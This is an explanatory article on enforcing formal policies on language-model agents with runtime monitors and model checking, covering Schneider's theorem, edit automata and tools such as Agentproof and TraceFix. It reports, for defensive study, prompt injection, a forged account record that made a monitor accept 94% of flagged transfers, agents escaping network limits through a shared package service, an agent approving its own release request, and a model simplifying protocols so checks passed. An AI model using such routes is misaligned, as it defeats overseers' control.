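# Enforcing formally verified policies on running language-model agents, and what the proofs leave uncovered

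## Agents, policies and monitors: the background

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, acts on other systems by issuing *tool calls*, which are structured requests to read, write, send or run something. Agents edit code, query databases, answer customers and send email. Some of these actions cannot be undone, so the organisations that deploy agents write *policies*, precise rules about which sequences of actions may occur. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish facts about programs, can show that a mathematical description of the software around the language model never breaks such a policy. A *runtime monitor* is a program that can apply the same policy while the agent runs, by checking each action before it takes effect. Most of these ideas are older than language models and come from operating-system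 security and the theory of concurrent programs.

### The agent loop

Ordinary software called the *agent framework* runs the agent. It gives the language model a text containing the operator's instructions, the user's task and a description of each available tool. The model produces more text. If this output contains a tool call in the agreed format (a tool's name plus arguments, such as a file path or a recipient's address), the framework parses the call and runs the tool. It then appends the tool's result to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call, or when the framework reaches a limit on steps or time.

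The language model only produces text, and the framework acts on that text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, uses the term *action boundary* for the interfaces through which the framework acts: file access, command execution, network communication and updates to stored state. A rule that must hold whatever the language model produces has to be enforced at this boundary.

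### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose a rule on a language model agent is to write it into the prompt, such as "Never send payroll data outside the company." This often works, but the instruction is only another input to the model. It makes a forbidden call less likely, and if the model still produces one, the framework runs it like any other call.

Other text the agent reads can also override the prompt. A language model takes in instructions and data as a single stream of tokens (fragments of words), with nothing that reliably separates the two. The model may therefore follow commands that an attacker has placed in a web page or an email, an attack known as *prompt injection*. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently bypassed both delimiters around untrusted text and detectors trained to spot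 embedded instructions.

A mistake or a misaligned objective can produce the same call without an attacker. The position paper therefore makes no assumption about how the language model behaves, and compares it to a program running on an operating system, whose kernel must cope with arbitrary requests from a hostile process. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language with a proved core for authorising tool calls, likewise requires the monitor to block a violating call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. Making no assumption about the language model simplifies verification, because nobody has to describe a neural network mathematically. In the formal model, the language model is a source that may emit any tool call at any moment, so a guarantee that holds against such a source still holds if the operator switches to a different language model.

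The position paper acknowledges two objections to outside controls: better-trained language models do resist many attacks, and the controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. A popular compromise is to have another language model review each proposed command. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, reports that many production frameworks do this. But nobody can specify which actions such a reviewer refuses after which histories, so there is nothing to prove about it, and an attacker can craft inputs against the reviewer too. This argument seems strong for rules that someone can state exactly. It is much weaker for a rule like "do no harm", because formal policy languages cannot express words such as *harmful* and *sensitive*, as the position paper concedes.

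### States, traces and two kinds of property

A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run. To state a rule exactly, we specify which traces are acceptable, usually with a *state machine*. A state machine has a set of states, a starting state, and a function that gives the next state for each event.

*Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) models a run as an infinite sequence of states σ = s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and treats a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Agents usually stop, so Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) use finite sequences instead in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of specification and enforcement methods. Their *plan* is a list of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and it satisfies a property when the finite trace it produces does.

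A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. More precisely, if a trace violates the property, it does so at some definite point, and no continuation of the trace can repair the violation. "No message leaves without approval" is a safety property because once an agent sends an unapproved message, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request for approval eventually gets an answer. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the formal condition. A set L of infinite traces is a liveness property if

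∀σ ∈ Σ\* ∃ρ ∈ Σ^ω : σ·ρ ∈ L,

where Σ is the set of events, Σ\* the finite traces and Σ^ω the infinite ones. In words, every finite beginning σ has some continuation ρ that satisfies the property. However long the approval request has waited, the answer could still come, so no finite observation ever refutes the claim. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which lets people take the two parts separately.

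A safety proof alone doesn't show that an agent gets any work done, since an agent that does nothing also sends no unapproved messages. Dantas and colleagues report on a study of agents on transactional tasks in which enforcement stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because a blocked agent tended to find another unsafe way to proceed. This is only one study, and the survey asks for independent replication.

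### The reference monitor

The idea of a small program that checks every request goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run arbitrary programs on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. He set three conditions for any mechanism that implements it.

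- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its checks mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs without the check, then those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody knows whether the other conditions hold.

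In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explained that requiring the mechanism to be small amounts to requiring that it can be proved correct.

Anderson's example of a failure was the Honeywell 635 computer, which had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. GCOS III could not serve as the mechanism itself because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson was also sceptical of the "tiger teams" that tested systems by trying to break in. An attack can reveal a flaw, but if it fails, the security of the system remains unknown, which is the basic reason for wanting proofs.

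Developers now claim that their monitors for agents meet the same three conditions. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy between the language model's client and the server that runs its tools. Every tool call passes through ARM's evaluation function. ARM runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot modify its rules, and it applies a fixed sequence of deterministic layers, any of which can deny the call. These claims are not equally strong. The paper assumes that the operator deploys ARM so that no other path to the tools exists. For the smallness condition, it relies on layers that people can analyse and test one at a time, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

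The condition "always invoked" is also called *complete mediation*. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For an agent, complete mediation means that every effect passes through the monitor.

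*Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the framework dispatches tool calls sees only the actions the agent declares. If one of the tools runs shell commands, a single declared action can hide a file read and an upload. Kairos therefore puts its monitor at the input and output layer of the host machine, and *Tether* infers what a command does from the system calls it makes. Agents can also get around network restrictions through shared services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards disabled, compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the restriction did not stop a shared package service from making outbound requests on their behalf.

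Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's conditions depends on a *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that the proof does not itself establish. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of hardware and software on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. "Harmlessly" here means that a failure outside the base may cause the system to refuse something it should have granted, but never to grant something it should have refused. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US national standards institute, gives the official US definition, which includes all the hardware, firmware and software responsible for enforcing the policy. A proof changes what must be trusted but does not eliminate the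 base. In *Agenra*, for example, the functions that check calls have proofs, but the compiler that turns them into machine code must still be trusted.

### A payroll example

For example, an office agent may be allowed to read a payroll file and send messages outside the company. Once it has read the file, the policy requires a person to approve each external message. Three kinds of event matter: *read* (the agent reads the payroll file), *approve* (a person approves one send) and *send* (a message goes outside). The policy is a state machine with four states. It starts in q0, and the table gives the next state for each event.

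| State | Meaning | read | approve | send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | file not read | q1 | q0 | q0 |
| q1 | file read, no approval in hand | q1 | q2 | bad |
| q2 | file read, one send approved | q2 | q2 | q1 |
| bad | policy violated | bad | bad | bad |

A trace satisfies the policy if it never reaches bad. The trace *send, read, approve, send* passes through q0, q1, q2 and q1, so it satisfies the policy. The trace *read, approve, send, send* reaches bad at its last event, because the first send used up the only approval. No transition leads out of bad, which is how the machine represents a safety property.

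The policy is deliberately crude. It records that the agent has read the payroll file, but doesn't check whether a particular message contains a salary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that such caution is common because nobody can yet track which inputs influenced which parts of a language model's output, so the safe assumption is that every input influenced all of it. Once the agent has read the file, even a message about lunch needs approval. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of approval step a *prescript*, a rule that makes room for human judgment before access.

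To turn the policy into a monitor, we can use the definition in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), where a monitor has an initial state, a decision function and an update function. The decision function takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The update function changes the state after the agent's other steps. Here the initial state is q0, and the decision function refuses only a *send* in state q1. The refused message never goes out and the monitor stays in q1, so a run under the monitor should never reach bad.

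That "should" leaves three questions open. The first is whether the policy is right in the model. Model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states, can confirm that the monitored machine never enters the state *bad*, but that state may not cover everything the company fears. The trace *read, approve, read, send* satisfies the policy, although the second read may have put figures into the message that the approver never saw. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

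Anderson required a demonstration, separate from the proof about the model, that the implementation corresponds to the model. The modern version is a *refinement* proof, which matches each step of the code to an allowed step of the model. In the office example, the running system could depart from the model if a shell command opened the payroll file without producing a *read* event, or if the framework retried a slow send and delivered two messages on one approval. The table would still be correct even though the payroll data had been sent outside the office.

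The model's table does not record how long messages take to leave, but an outsider can observe the delay. Before the agent reads the payroll file, its messages leave at once. Afterwards, each one waits for a person to approve it. A correspondent who notices that replies have slowed from seconds to minutes may guess that the agent has opened the file, even though every message carried an approval. An unintended observable like this delay is called a *side channel*.

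## Which policies a runtime monitor can enforce

The payroll policy is well suited to a monitor because only an external send can violate it. Many reasonable rules lack this form. A company may want its agent to send a confirmation after every refund, or to give every customer an honest answer. A theory dating from 2000 explains why a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce either rule as stated.

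### Schneider's theorem

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when the next step would break the policy. This class includes firewalls and reference monitors but not compilers and theorem provers, because those analyse the program itself and so have information about runs that have not happened.

He defined a policy very broadly, as any test on the whole set of runs a program can produce. He then asked what a monitor of this kind has to go on. Write P(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable". There are three premises:

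1. The monitor judges each run by itself. It has no access to the other runs the program might have produced, so the policy must have the form "P(σ) holds for every run σ".
2. The monitor cannot use the future. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ. The program might stop right after τ, so a monitor that lets τ through in the hope of a later repair may have permitted a bad run.
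3. The monitor rejects a bad run after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Together, the premises imply that every run that violates the policy has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, so the policy is a safety property. If a policy is not a safety property, no monitor in this class enforces exactly that policy.

A runtime monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

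Schneider specified enforceable policies with *security automata*. A security automaton has a countable set Q of states, a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states, a countable set I of input symbols (the events), and a transition function δ : Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the set of possible next states for each state and event. The automaton keeps a set Q′ of current states, which starts as Q₀. On each event s, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′, and it rejects the run if Q′ becomes empty. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for a send. The payroll table becomes a security automaton if we delete the state *bad* and every transition into it.

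Stopping the whole program is drastic, so a monitor for an agent would more naturally refuse the action and let the agent continue. Schneider argued that giving the monitor this choice does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. He also showed that two monitors run in tandem enforce both policies, so a company can add rules one at a time.

A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one, but it refuses some acceptable runs. This is the usual way around premise 1. Whether a message reveals a salary depends on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different. Secrecy in this sense (*noninterference*) therefore concerns pairs of runs, and no monitor of single runs can test it. The payroll policy is a rough substitute that a monitor can test, but enforcing it delays the message about lunch.

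### Holding events back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) tre
ats the monitor as an editor of the event stream. A *truncation automaton* can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A *suppression automaton* can also drop individual events, an *insertion automaton* can add events, and an *edit automaton* can do both.

Two requirements have been proposed for enforcement by a monitor that changes events. Enforcement is *sound* if every trace the monitor outputs satisfies the policy. It is *transparent* if the monitor preserves the meaning of every trace that already satisfied the policy. An unsound monitor can let a forbidden payment go out, perhaps irreversibly. If enforcement isn't transparent, the monitor can block or alter legitimate work, and people may look for ways to avoid using it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that lets nothing through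 is sound for any policy that an empty trace satisfies.

The main example is a market where customers take apples and must pay for them. When a customer takes apples, the automaton holds that event back. If the customer then pays, it releases both events together. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and drops the purchase. The general construction holds back events until the whole sequence so far satisfies the policy, then releases them. This lets an edit automaton soundly and transparently enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check. Premise 2 does not constrain it because the unfinished sequence never reaches the outside world. Premise 3 rules out no properties here because a finite run is its own finite beginning.

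The result is weaker than it sounds. If the monitor must output each acceptable event before it considers the next one, and the program may attempt any sequence of events, then edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues say that this lockstep standard is often the right one for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they continue. An agent is such a program, because the language model chooses its next call after reading the result of the last one. The framework can hold an outgoing email and tell the agent that the message is queued, but it can't hold a database query whose answer the agent needs.

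The general construction's other weakness is how it handles runs that violate the policy. If one refund never gets its confirmation, the construction holds back that refund and every later event, including confirmed refunds, because the sequence as a whole never becomes acceptable. It still counts as transparent, because transparency only requires preserving runs that satisfy the policy from start to finish.

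Premise 2 also weakens if something other than the monitor restricts what the program can do next. Ligatti and colleagues describe a rule that a program must close its open resources before it exits. If a tool has already inserted the closing code at every exit, even a truncation automaton can safely let the program open a resource. For agents, the framework's code has to impose such restrictions, because nobody can guarantee what the language model will do next.

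### Events that a monitor can only observe

For a service that runs indefinitely, the obvious way to satisfy premise 3 is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. This turns the rule into a safety property, but the passage of time can then violate it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, addresses this problem by dividing events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, such as clock ticks, which it can't.

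A monitor can enforce some timing policies but not others. It can enforce a policy that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure, by counting ticks after each failure and refusing logins until enough have passed. It can't enforce a policy that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The monitor must accept a request followed by three ticks, since the delivery could still arrive in time. If no delivery has arrived by the fourth tick, that tick violates the policy, and the monitor can't prevent it.

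The general condition for enforceability is stricter than safety. Let O be the set of events the monitor can observe but not prevent, and U the set of traces that can occur. A policy P meets the condition if every trace in U that violates P has a finite beginning that does not end in an event from O and cannot be extended within U to a trace that satisfies P. In other words, every violation must be due to an event the monitor can control. If a finite-state machine describes the policy, an algorithm can decide whether the policy is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor, but the decision problem is PSPACE-complete and so may be very slow to solve in the worst case. No algorithm can decide enforceability for all policies described by context-free languages, a larger class.

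Tool calls are an agent's controllable events, because the framework can block them. Timeouts, tool replies and a person's failure to respond are only observable, meaning the framework can detect them but not prevent them. It can keep a reply from reaching the language model, but by then the tool has already acted.

The distinction matters for how a company words its approval rules. A monitor can enforce "No send may rely on an approval more than an hour old", since only a send can break it. Only the passing of time can break the rule "A person must answer each request within an hour", so the monitor cannot enforce it. When the hour is up, the monitor can raise an alarm or treat the silence as a refusal, but it cannot make the person answer.

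### Four rules for an office agent

A monitor can enforce the rule *no external send without approval* in the same way as the payroll policy, but "send" is hard to define. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and that the definition must include them all.

The policy "every refund eventually gets a confirmation" is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it. If the confirmation is a message from the agent to the customer, an edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent has produced the message and then release both, or it can insert a standard message. If the confirmation is the bank's reply, holding the refund doesn't work, because the bank will never confirm a refund it hasn't received. A deadline doesn't help, as the request and delivery example shows. The company could settle for a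 rule such as "no new refund while an earlier one lacks confirmation", which a monitor can enforce and which limits unconfirmed refunds to one.

A monitor can enforce a limit of 500 dollars a day across all sessions, because only a payment can violate the limit and the monitor can block payments. It must store the day's total *s* between sessions. It permits a payment of *a* dollars only if *s* + *a* ≤ 500, and then adds *a* to *s*. The monitor can observe the change of day at midnight but not prevent it, which does no harm because a new day only loosens the limit.

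The sessions must share the total, and the monitor must check and update it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if 300 dollars had already been spent and two sessions each proposed a 150-dollar payment at the same moment, each check would give 450, but the two payments would bring the total to 600. The company could avoid shared state by giving each of ten sessions its own limit of 50 dollars. That is sound but not transparent, because it would refuse a 60-dollar payment even on a day when no other session spends anything. Timeouts also force a choice between soundness and transparency. If a payment call times out, the money may or may not have moved, and a sound monitor has to count it as spent until the outcome is known.

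No policy over tool calls and replies can state the rule "never mislead the customer", because the same *send* event may carry a true sentence or a misleading one. Whether a sentence misleads depends on what its words mean, what the facts are and what the customer will conclude. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) put rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class, outside the scope of monitors that check the structure of events. They tested general rules about risky actions on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve content such as misinformation or bad advice. The rules did not separate unsafe records from safe ones well, flagging 23.6% of the former and 16.3% of the latter.

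A company that wants to stop its agent from misleading customers can enforce a substitute rule, such as allowing the agent to quote only prices that a lookup has returned. It can also have a classifier label each message and have the monitor refuse those labelled misleading. The monitor would enforce the rule about labels exactly, but how often customers are misled would depend on the classifier's errors.

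### Policies that depend on history

The finite tables used so far become awkward when a rule concerns many payees or files. *First-order temporal logic* can express such rules directly, because its formulas can range over data and refer to the past. The metric version adds time limits. Writing ◆ for "at this or some earlier point", one of the rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested is

for every action a: destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a).

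Four similar rules require approval before removing protections, moving money, sending data out or changing device settings. The team ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, on recorded attacks from STAC, whose 483 attack chains combine calls that each look harmless. They also applied the rules to recordings of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), a rate the team considers too high for automatic blocking.

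The logic contributed little to the detections. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, because the user speaks only once, at the start, so the formula flagged every risky action, as a list of keywords would have. Approvals do occur in recordings where the user takes part throughout. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before a call that changes data.

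Using history reduced false alarms in the banking tasks but also reduced detection. Flagging every transfer raised false alarms in 44% of harmless runs and had a detection rate of 79.2%. Flagging a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data lowered these rates to 24% and 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs with many language models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

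The payee rule accepted any text formatted like an account record, so an attacker could forge one. In the team's test, one planted line made the monitor accept 94% of the banking transfers it had previously flagged. The equivalent rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases. This violates Schneider's assumption that the monitor's input must correspond to what the program actually did. The repaired rule accepted a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent itself had issued. None of the planted lines then worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same.

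Without an attacker, the weak and repaired rules gave identical verdicts, so tests on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the difference. The repair doesn't help if the attacker controls the lookup tool. The study only replayed recordings, so it did not test what an agent would do after a refusal.

### Adding places to the trace

A monitor can enforce some rules about where data could end up by checking the present state of the network. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations and must keep casualty records away from unauthorised computers. One of its rules forbids any chain of open channels from a record to such a computer. The monitor blocks the last channel in the chain from opening, before any record has moved.

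This rule needs *reachability*, the existence of a path of any length, and no single first-order formula defines reachability for finite networks of every size. Adding operators for time doesn't help, because they range over moments and not over the links that exist at one moment. The paper concedes that this argument has limited practical force. If the number of computers has a known bound, a long formula can list the possible paths.

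The framework therefore uses separate monitors for space, time and the content of text. It tries each call on a copy of its world model and commits the call only if the monitors' combined verdict permits it. In the evacuation scenario, each monitor alone let seven of nine hand-written attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped every attack, provided the framework also refused calls judged only presumably wrong. They also missed nothing in 400 randomly varied scenarios. However, Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks around their own rules, and their content monitor is a list of cue words, so a paraphrase would defeat it.

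They also measured how refusals affected deliveries, in 400 simulated missions with a simple scripted planner. The monitors reduced the share of missions that reached a forbidden state from 77% to zero, but deliveries fell from 100% to 85%, because the other 15% of missions had no permitted destination within reach. The framework can't express rules about the future, such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

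Two faults turned up in the framework itself. Three tools could place a record on a computer without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could approve its own request to release records because it had access to the tool that grants permission. The team extended the check to the three tools and made the monitor record who issued each permission and disregard any that came from the agent.

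## What model checking a policy establishes

A monitor blocks a forbidden call when the agent proposes it. Before deploying an agent, developers also want to know whether its workflow permits such a call at all. Model checking can establish this for every run of a mathematical model of the workflow, while tests cover only the runs that somebody tries. How useful the result is depends on what the model includes.

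### The product of a workflow and a policy

Many agent frameworks represent a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a request for human approval, and an edge from one node to another means the second step may follow the first. Let V be the set of nodes and v₀ the starting node, and let σ(v) be the event step v adds to the trace. The policy is a state machine like the payroll table, with states Q, starting state q₀ and transition function δ.

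The checker combines the two into a single machine, the *product*. Its states are pairs (v, q), where v is the step the workflow has just taken and q is the policy state after that step. For every edge from v to u, the product has a transition

(v, q) → (u, δ(q, σ(u))).

The checker starts with the pair for v₀, then explores the pairs one transition away, then those two away, and so on, never exploring a pair twice. If it reaches a pair whose policy state is *bad*, it returns the path from the start to that pair as a *counterexample*. If it runs out of new pairs first, no path through the graph violates the policy. The search always ends because there are at most |V| × |Q| pairs.

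Suppose the payroll workflow has six nodes: start, read, summarise, approve, send and end. They should run in that order, but a developer has mistakenly added an edge from summarise to send. The policy has four states, so there are 24 pairs of node and policy state. The start, summarise and end nodes leave the policy state unchanged.

| Pair explored | Pairs that can follow |
|---|---|
| (start, q0) | (read, q1) |
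| (read, q1) | (summarise, q1) |
| (summarise, q1) | (approve, q2) and (send, bad) |

The search stops at (send, bad) and returns the counterexample *start, read, summarise, send*. The developer removes the mistaken edge and runs the search again. It now reaches six pairs, none of which contains the bad state: (start, q0), (read, q1), (summarise, q1), (approve, q2), (send, q1) and (end, q1).

These six pairs can cover infinitely many runs. Suppose the developer adds an edge from send back to summarise, so the agent can write any number of messages. After a send, the workflow returns to (summarise, q1), which the search has already explored. The pair determines everything that can happen next, so exploring it again would reveal nothing new, and the result holds however many messages the agent writes.

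If the graph has an edge from send to itself, so that the workflow can retry a slow message, the search goes from (send, q1) to (send, bad) because the first send used up the approval. But if the framework retries inside the send tool, the graph has no such edge and the search finds no violation.

### Agentproof

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automated this construction in *Agentproof*. Their tool converts workflows written for four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK) into the same kind of graph. Using a general-purpose model checker instead requires rewriting the workflow by hand in the checker's own language, which takes about 60 lines for an eight-node email workflow.

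Six of Agentproof's checks need only the graph. They test whether every exit is reachable, whether every reachable step can lead to an exit, and whether any non-exit step is a dead end. They also test whether all edges out of a routing step are conditional, whether each tool step declares its tools, and whether at least one step involves a person. The faulty payroll workflow passes this last check because it has an approve step, even though the mistaken edge bypasses it. An optional stricter version deletes every step that involves a person and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. This version finds the error because *send* is still reachable in the faulty workflow.

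Agentproof expresses rules about order in a small policy language with seven forms. A policy can forbid an event, require one condition to hold until another occurs, or require a response within a fixed number of steps. It can also require that one event follow another, or that a chain of events do so. Two policies can be joined with AND or OR. Agentproof reports a violation of *a → F b* only if *a* happens again before *b*, although the form looks like the liveness property "b eventually follows a".

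This makes some policies much weaker than they look. The team's "Deploy approval" example is *deploy → F approve*. By the definition above, it accepts a run that deploys without approval and then stops, as well as a run in which approval comes after deployment. The company presumably wants an approval before each deployment, but the language cannot express that rule directly because it has no operators that refer to the past.

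Agentproof uses the same automaton before deployment and at run time, so nobody has to write the policy twice and risk a mismatch. At run time, each event advances the automaton by one table lookup, and a violation triggers a warning, block, halt or escalation, depending on the configuration. The search before deployment can also cover paths that tests miss. In one workflow, it found a missing review step on a path that ten random runs had not taken.

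Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. It found structural defects in five and reported that ten had no human step, although some of those ten may not need one. The team deliberately included typical defects, so the results show that the tool can detect them, and the team does not offer the figures as an estimate of how common such defects are in practice. All 15 policies they tried could be written in the tool's policy language, but the team had designed both the policies and the language. The structural checks were fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

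A clean result also depends on the extracted graph being accurate. In LangGraph workflows, the extractor identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it misses an approval step with another name. Presumably it would also count a step called *human_summary* that requests no human input, which is the more dangerous mistake. The team tested extraction on 27 simplified examples and has not yet measured it on production code. Some frameworks let a running workflow add agents or change its transitions, after which the earlier result no longer applies.

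The search may also report a path that the program's conditions rule out, because it treats every conditional edge as possible. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### When the language model chooses the order

Dantas and colleagues point out that static checks of this kind need a finite graph fixed in advance, while most deployed agents decide on each step as they go. AgentVerify, a system covered in their survey, handles this by modelling the agent framework as a finite-state machine and the language model as a *nondeterministic oracle* that may pick any option available in each state. The options have no probabilities attached, so the checker has to explore all of them. AgentVerify states its requirements on memory, tool calls and contact with people in temporal logic. The survey places it among studies at high risk of bias, mostly because their evaluations are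 thin, so the idea deserves more confidence than any performance figures.

When an oracle replaces the fixed graph, the payroll workflow becomes a loop in which the agent can call any tool at any time. A search finds a violation after two events, *read* and *send*. This result is correct but only confirms that the workflow imposes no order of its own. If the developer then adds the payroll monitor to the model, the search reaches q0, q1 and q2 but never *bad*.

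A person can check a three-state model by hand. Model checking becomes useful when the model also contains retries, crashes, late approvals and several sessions, because people overlook some of the combinations.

### Several agents at once

The number of combinations grows quickly when agents run at the same time, because their steps can interleave in many orders. *TLA+* is a mathematical language for describing such systems by their initial states and possible transitions. Its model checker, *TLC*, explores the reachable states and returns a counterexample if a property fails. Programmers can also write in *PlusCal*, a notation closer to ordinary code, which a tool translates into TLA+.

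In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model designed protocols for teams of three to seven agents that share resources and, in most tasks, exchange messages. It wrote each agent's part in PlusCal, with an explicit either/or wherever the agent might have a choice. TLC then searched for deadlocks, in which no agent can proceed, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread at the end. When TLC found a violation, the language model used the counterexample to revise the protocol.

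In one recurring fault, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving a fixed number of messages. If a worker's tool call failed and the worker resent its message, no agent was left to receive it. People tend to miss such faults because they occur only when something fails at a particular moment. Of the 48 protocols, 30 passed TLC at the first attempt and the rest passed after at most four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million distinct states, and TLC checked each protocol in less than a minute.

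The search had limits, by default three waiting messages per channel. Xia and colleagues made TLC report any run that would exceed a limit as a violation instead of silently skipping it. They did not check whether the agents ever finish, because a reviewer in a valid protocol may keep rejecting drafts forever.

The running agents may not follow the protocol that TLC checked. Each agent receives its part as text in its prompt. A monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels and requests for undeclared locks, and the locks prevent simultaneous access, but nothing enforces the order of an agent's steps. Every protocol had passed the deadlock check, but when GPT-5 mini ran the agents, 8.8% of monitored runs ended in deadlock or in livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that departed from the verified order.

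Without the monitor's checks on channels and locks, the rate was 21.1%. The team also tried a mediator that handled every lock and message for the agents, which lowered the rate to 4.5%. But only 44.7% of runs with the mediator met all their objectives, compared with 81.5% under the lighter monitor, because the mediator could not adapt when an ordinary tool failed.

Verifying the protocols still reduced deadlock and livelock, which ended 14.1% of runs with verified protocols and 31.1% with unverified ones, on 15 tasks with the same monitor. Part of this benefit depends on how the protocols were repaired. When the TLC model checker took too long, the language model sometimes simplified retries and branches until the search could finish. TLC's result then applied to a protocol that lacked some of the behaviour the task required.

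### Bounded searches and proofs for every size

The TLC model checker needs fixed values, such as the number of agents and the maximum queue length. A search that finds no violations covers only those values, so the policy could still fail with more agents or a longer queue.

Suppose a faulty monitor enforces the daily limit of 500 dollars by checking the total and updating it in two separate steps. TLC finds no violation in a model with one session, but with two sessions it finds the double payment from the earlier example. The one-session result is correct, but it is of no use to a company that runs two sessions.

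*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) reports a bounded model-checking result. EHV is a proposed architecture that compiles a policy into a grammar and stops the language model from producing any token the grammar forbids. Its main example concerns agents that recommend doses of a cancer drug for children. Sharma described the enforcement logic in TLA+ and checked the rule that the system denies every invalid action. The model checker, TLC, found 324 distinct states, with a depth of eight, and no violations.

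The model has one agent, a maximum policy version of five, and three actions named *safe_dosage*, *unsafe_dosage* and *escalate_case*. Those names suggest that the model assumes an answer to the hardest question, whether a given dose is safe. Sharma says it also leaves out agents acting at the same time, realistic conflicts between policy updates, and unlimited sequences of updates.

None of the model's five variables is a clock. In the proposed design, an ordinary policy update can take up to 59 seconds to take effect. Sharma estimates that agents in a large healthcare deployment could take about 8,194 actions under the old policy in that time. Model checking could report zero violations even if agents took all of those actions.

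Sharma defends small models with the *small-scope hypothesis*, which holds that most design errors already appear in small instances of a system. This seems reasonable, and the double payment needs only two sessions. But checking can only find errors that involve things the model includes, so a model with only one agent can't reveal a conflict between two.

To cover every size, we need a proof. The usual method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a statement that satisfies three conditions:

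1. It holds in every initial state.
2. If it holds before a transition, it holds afterwards.
3. It implies the safety property.

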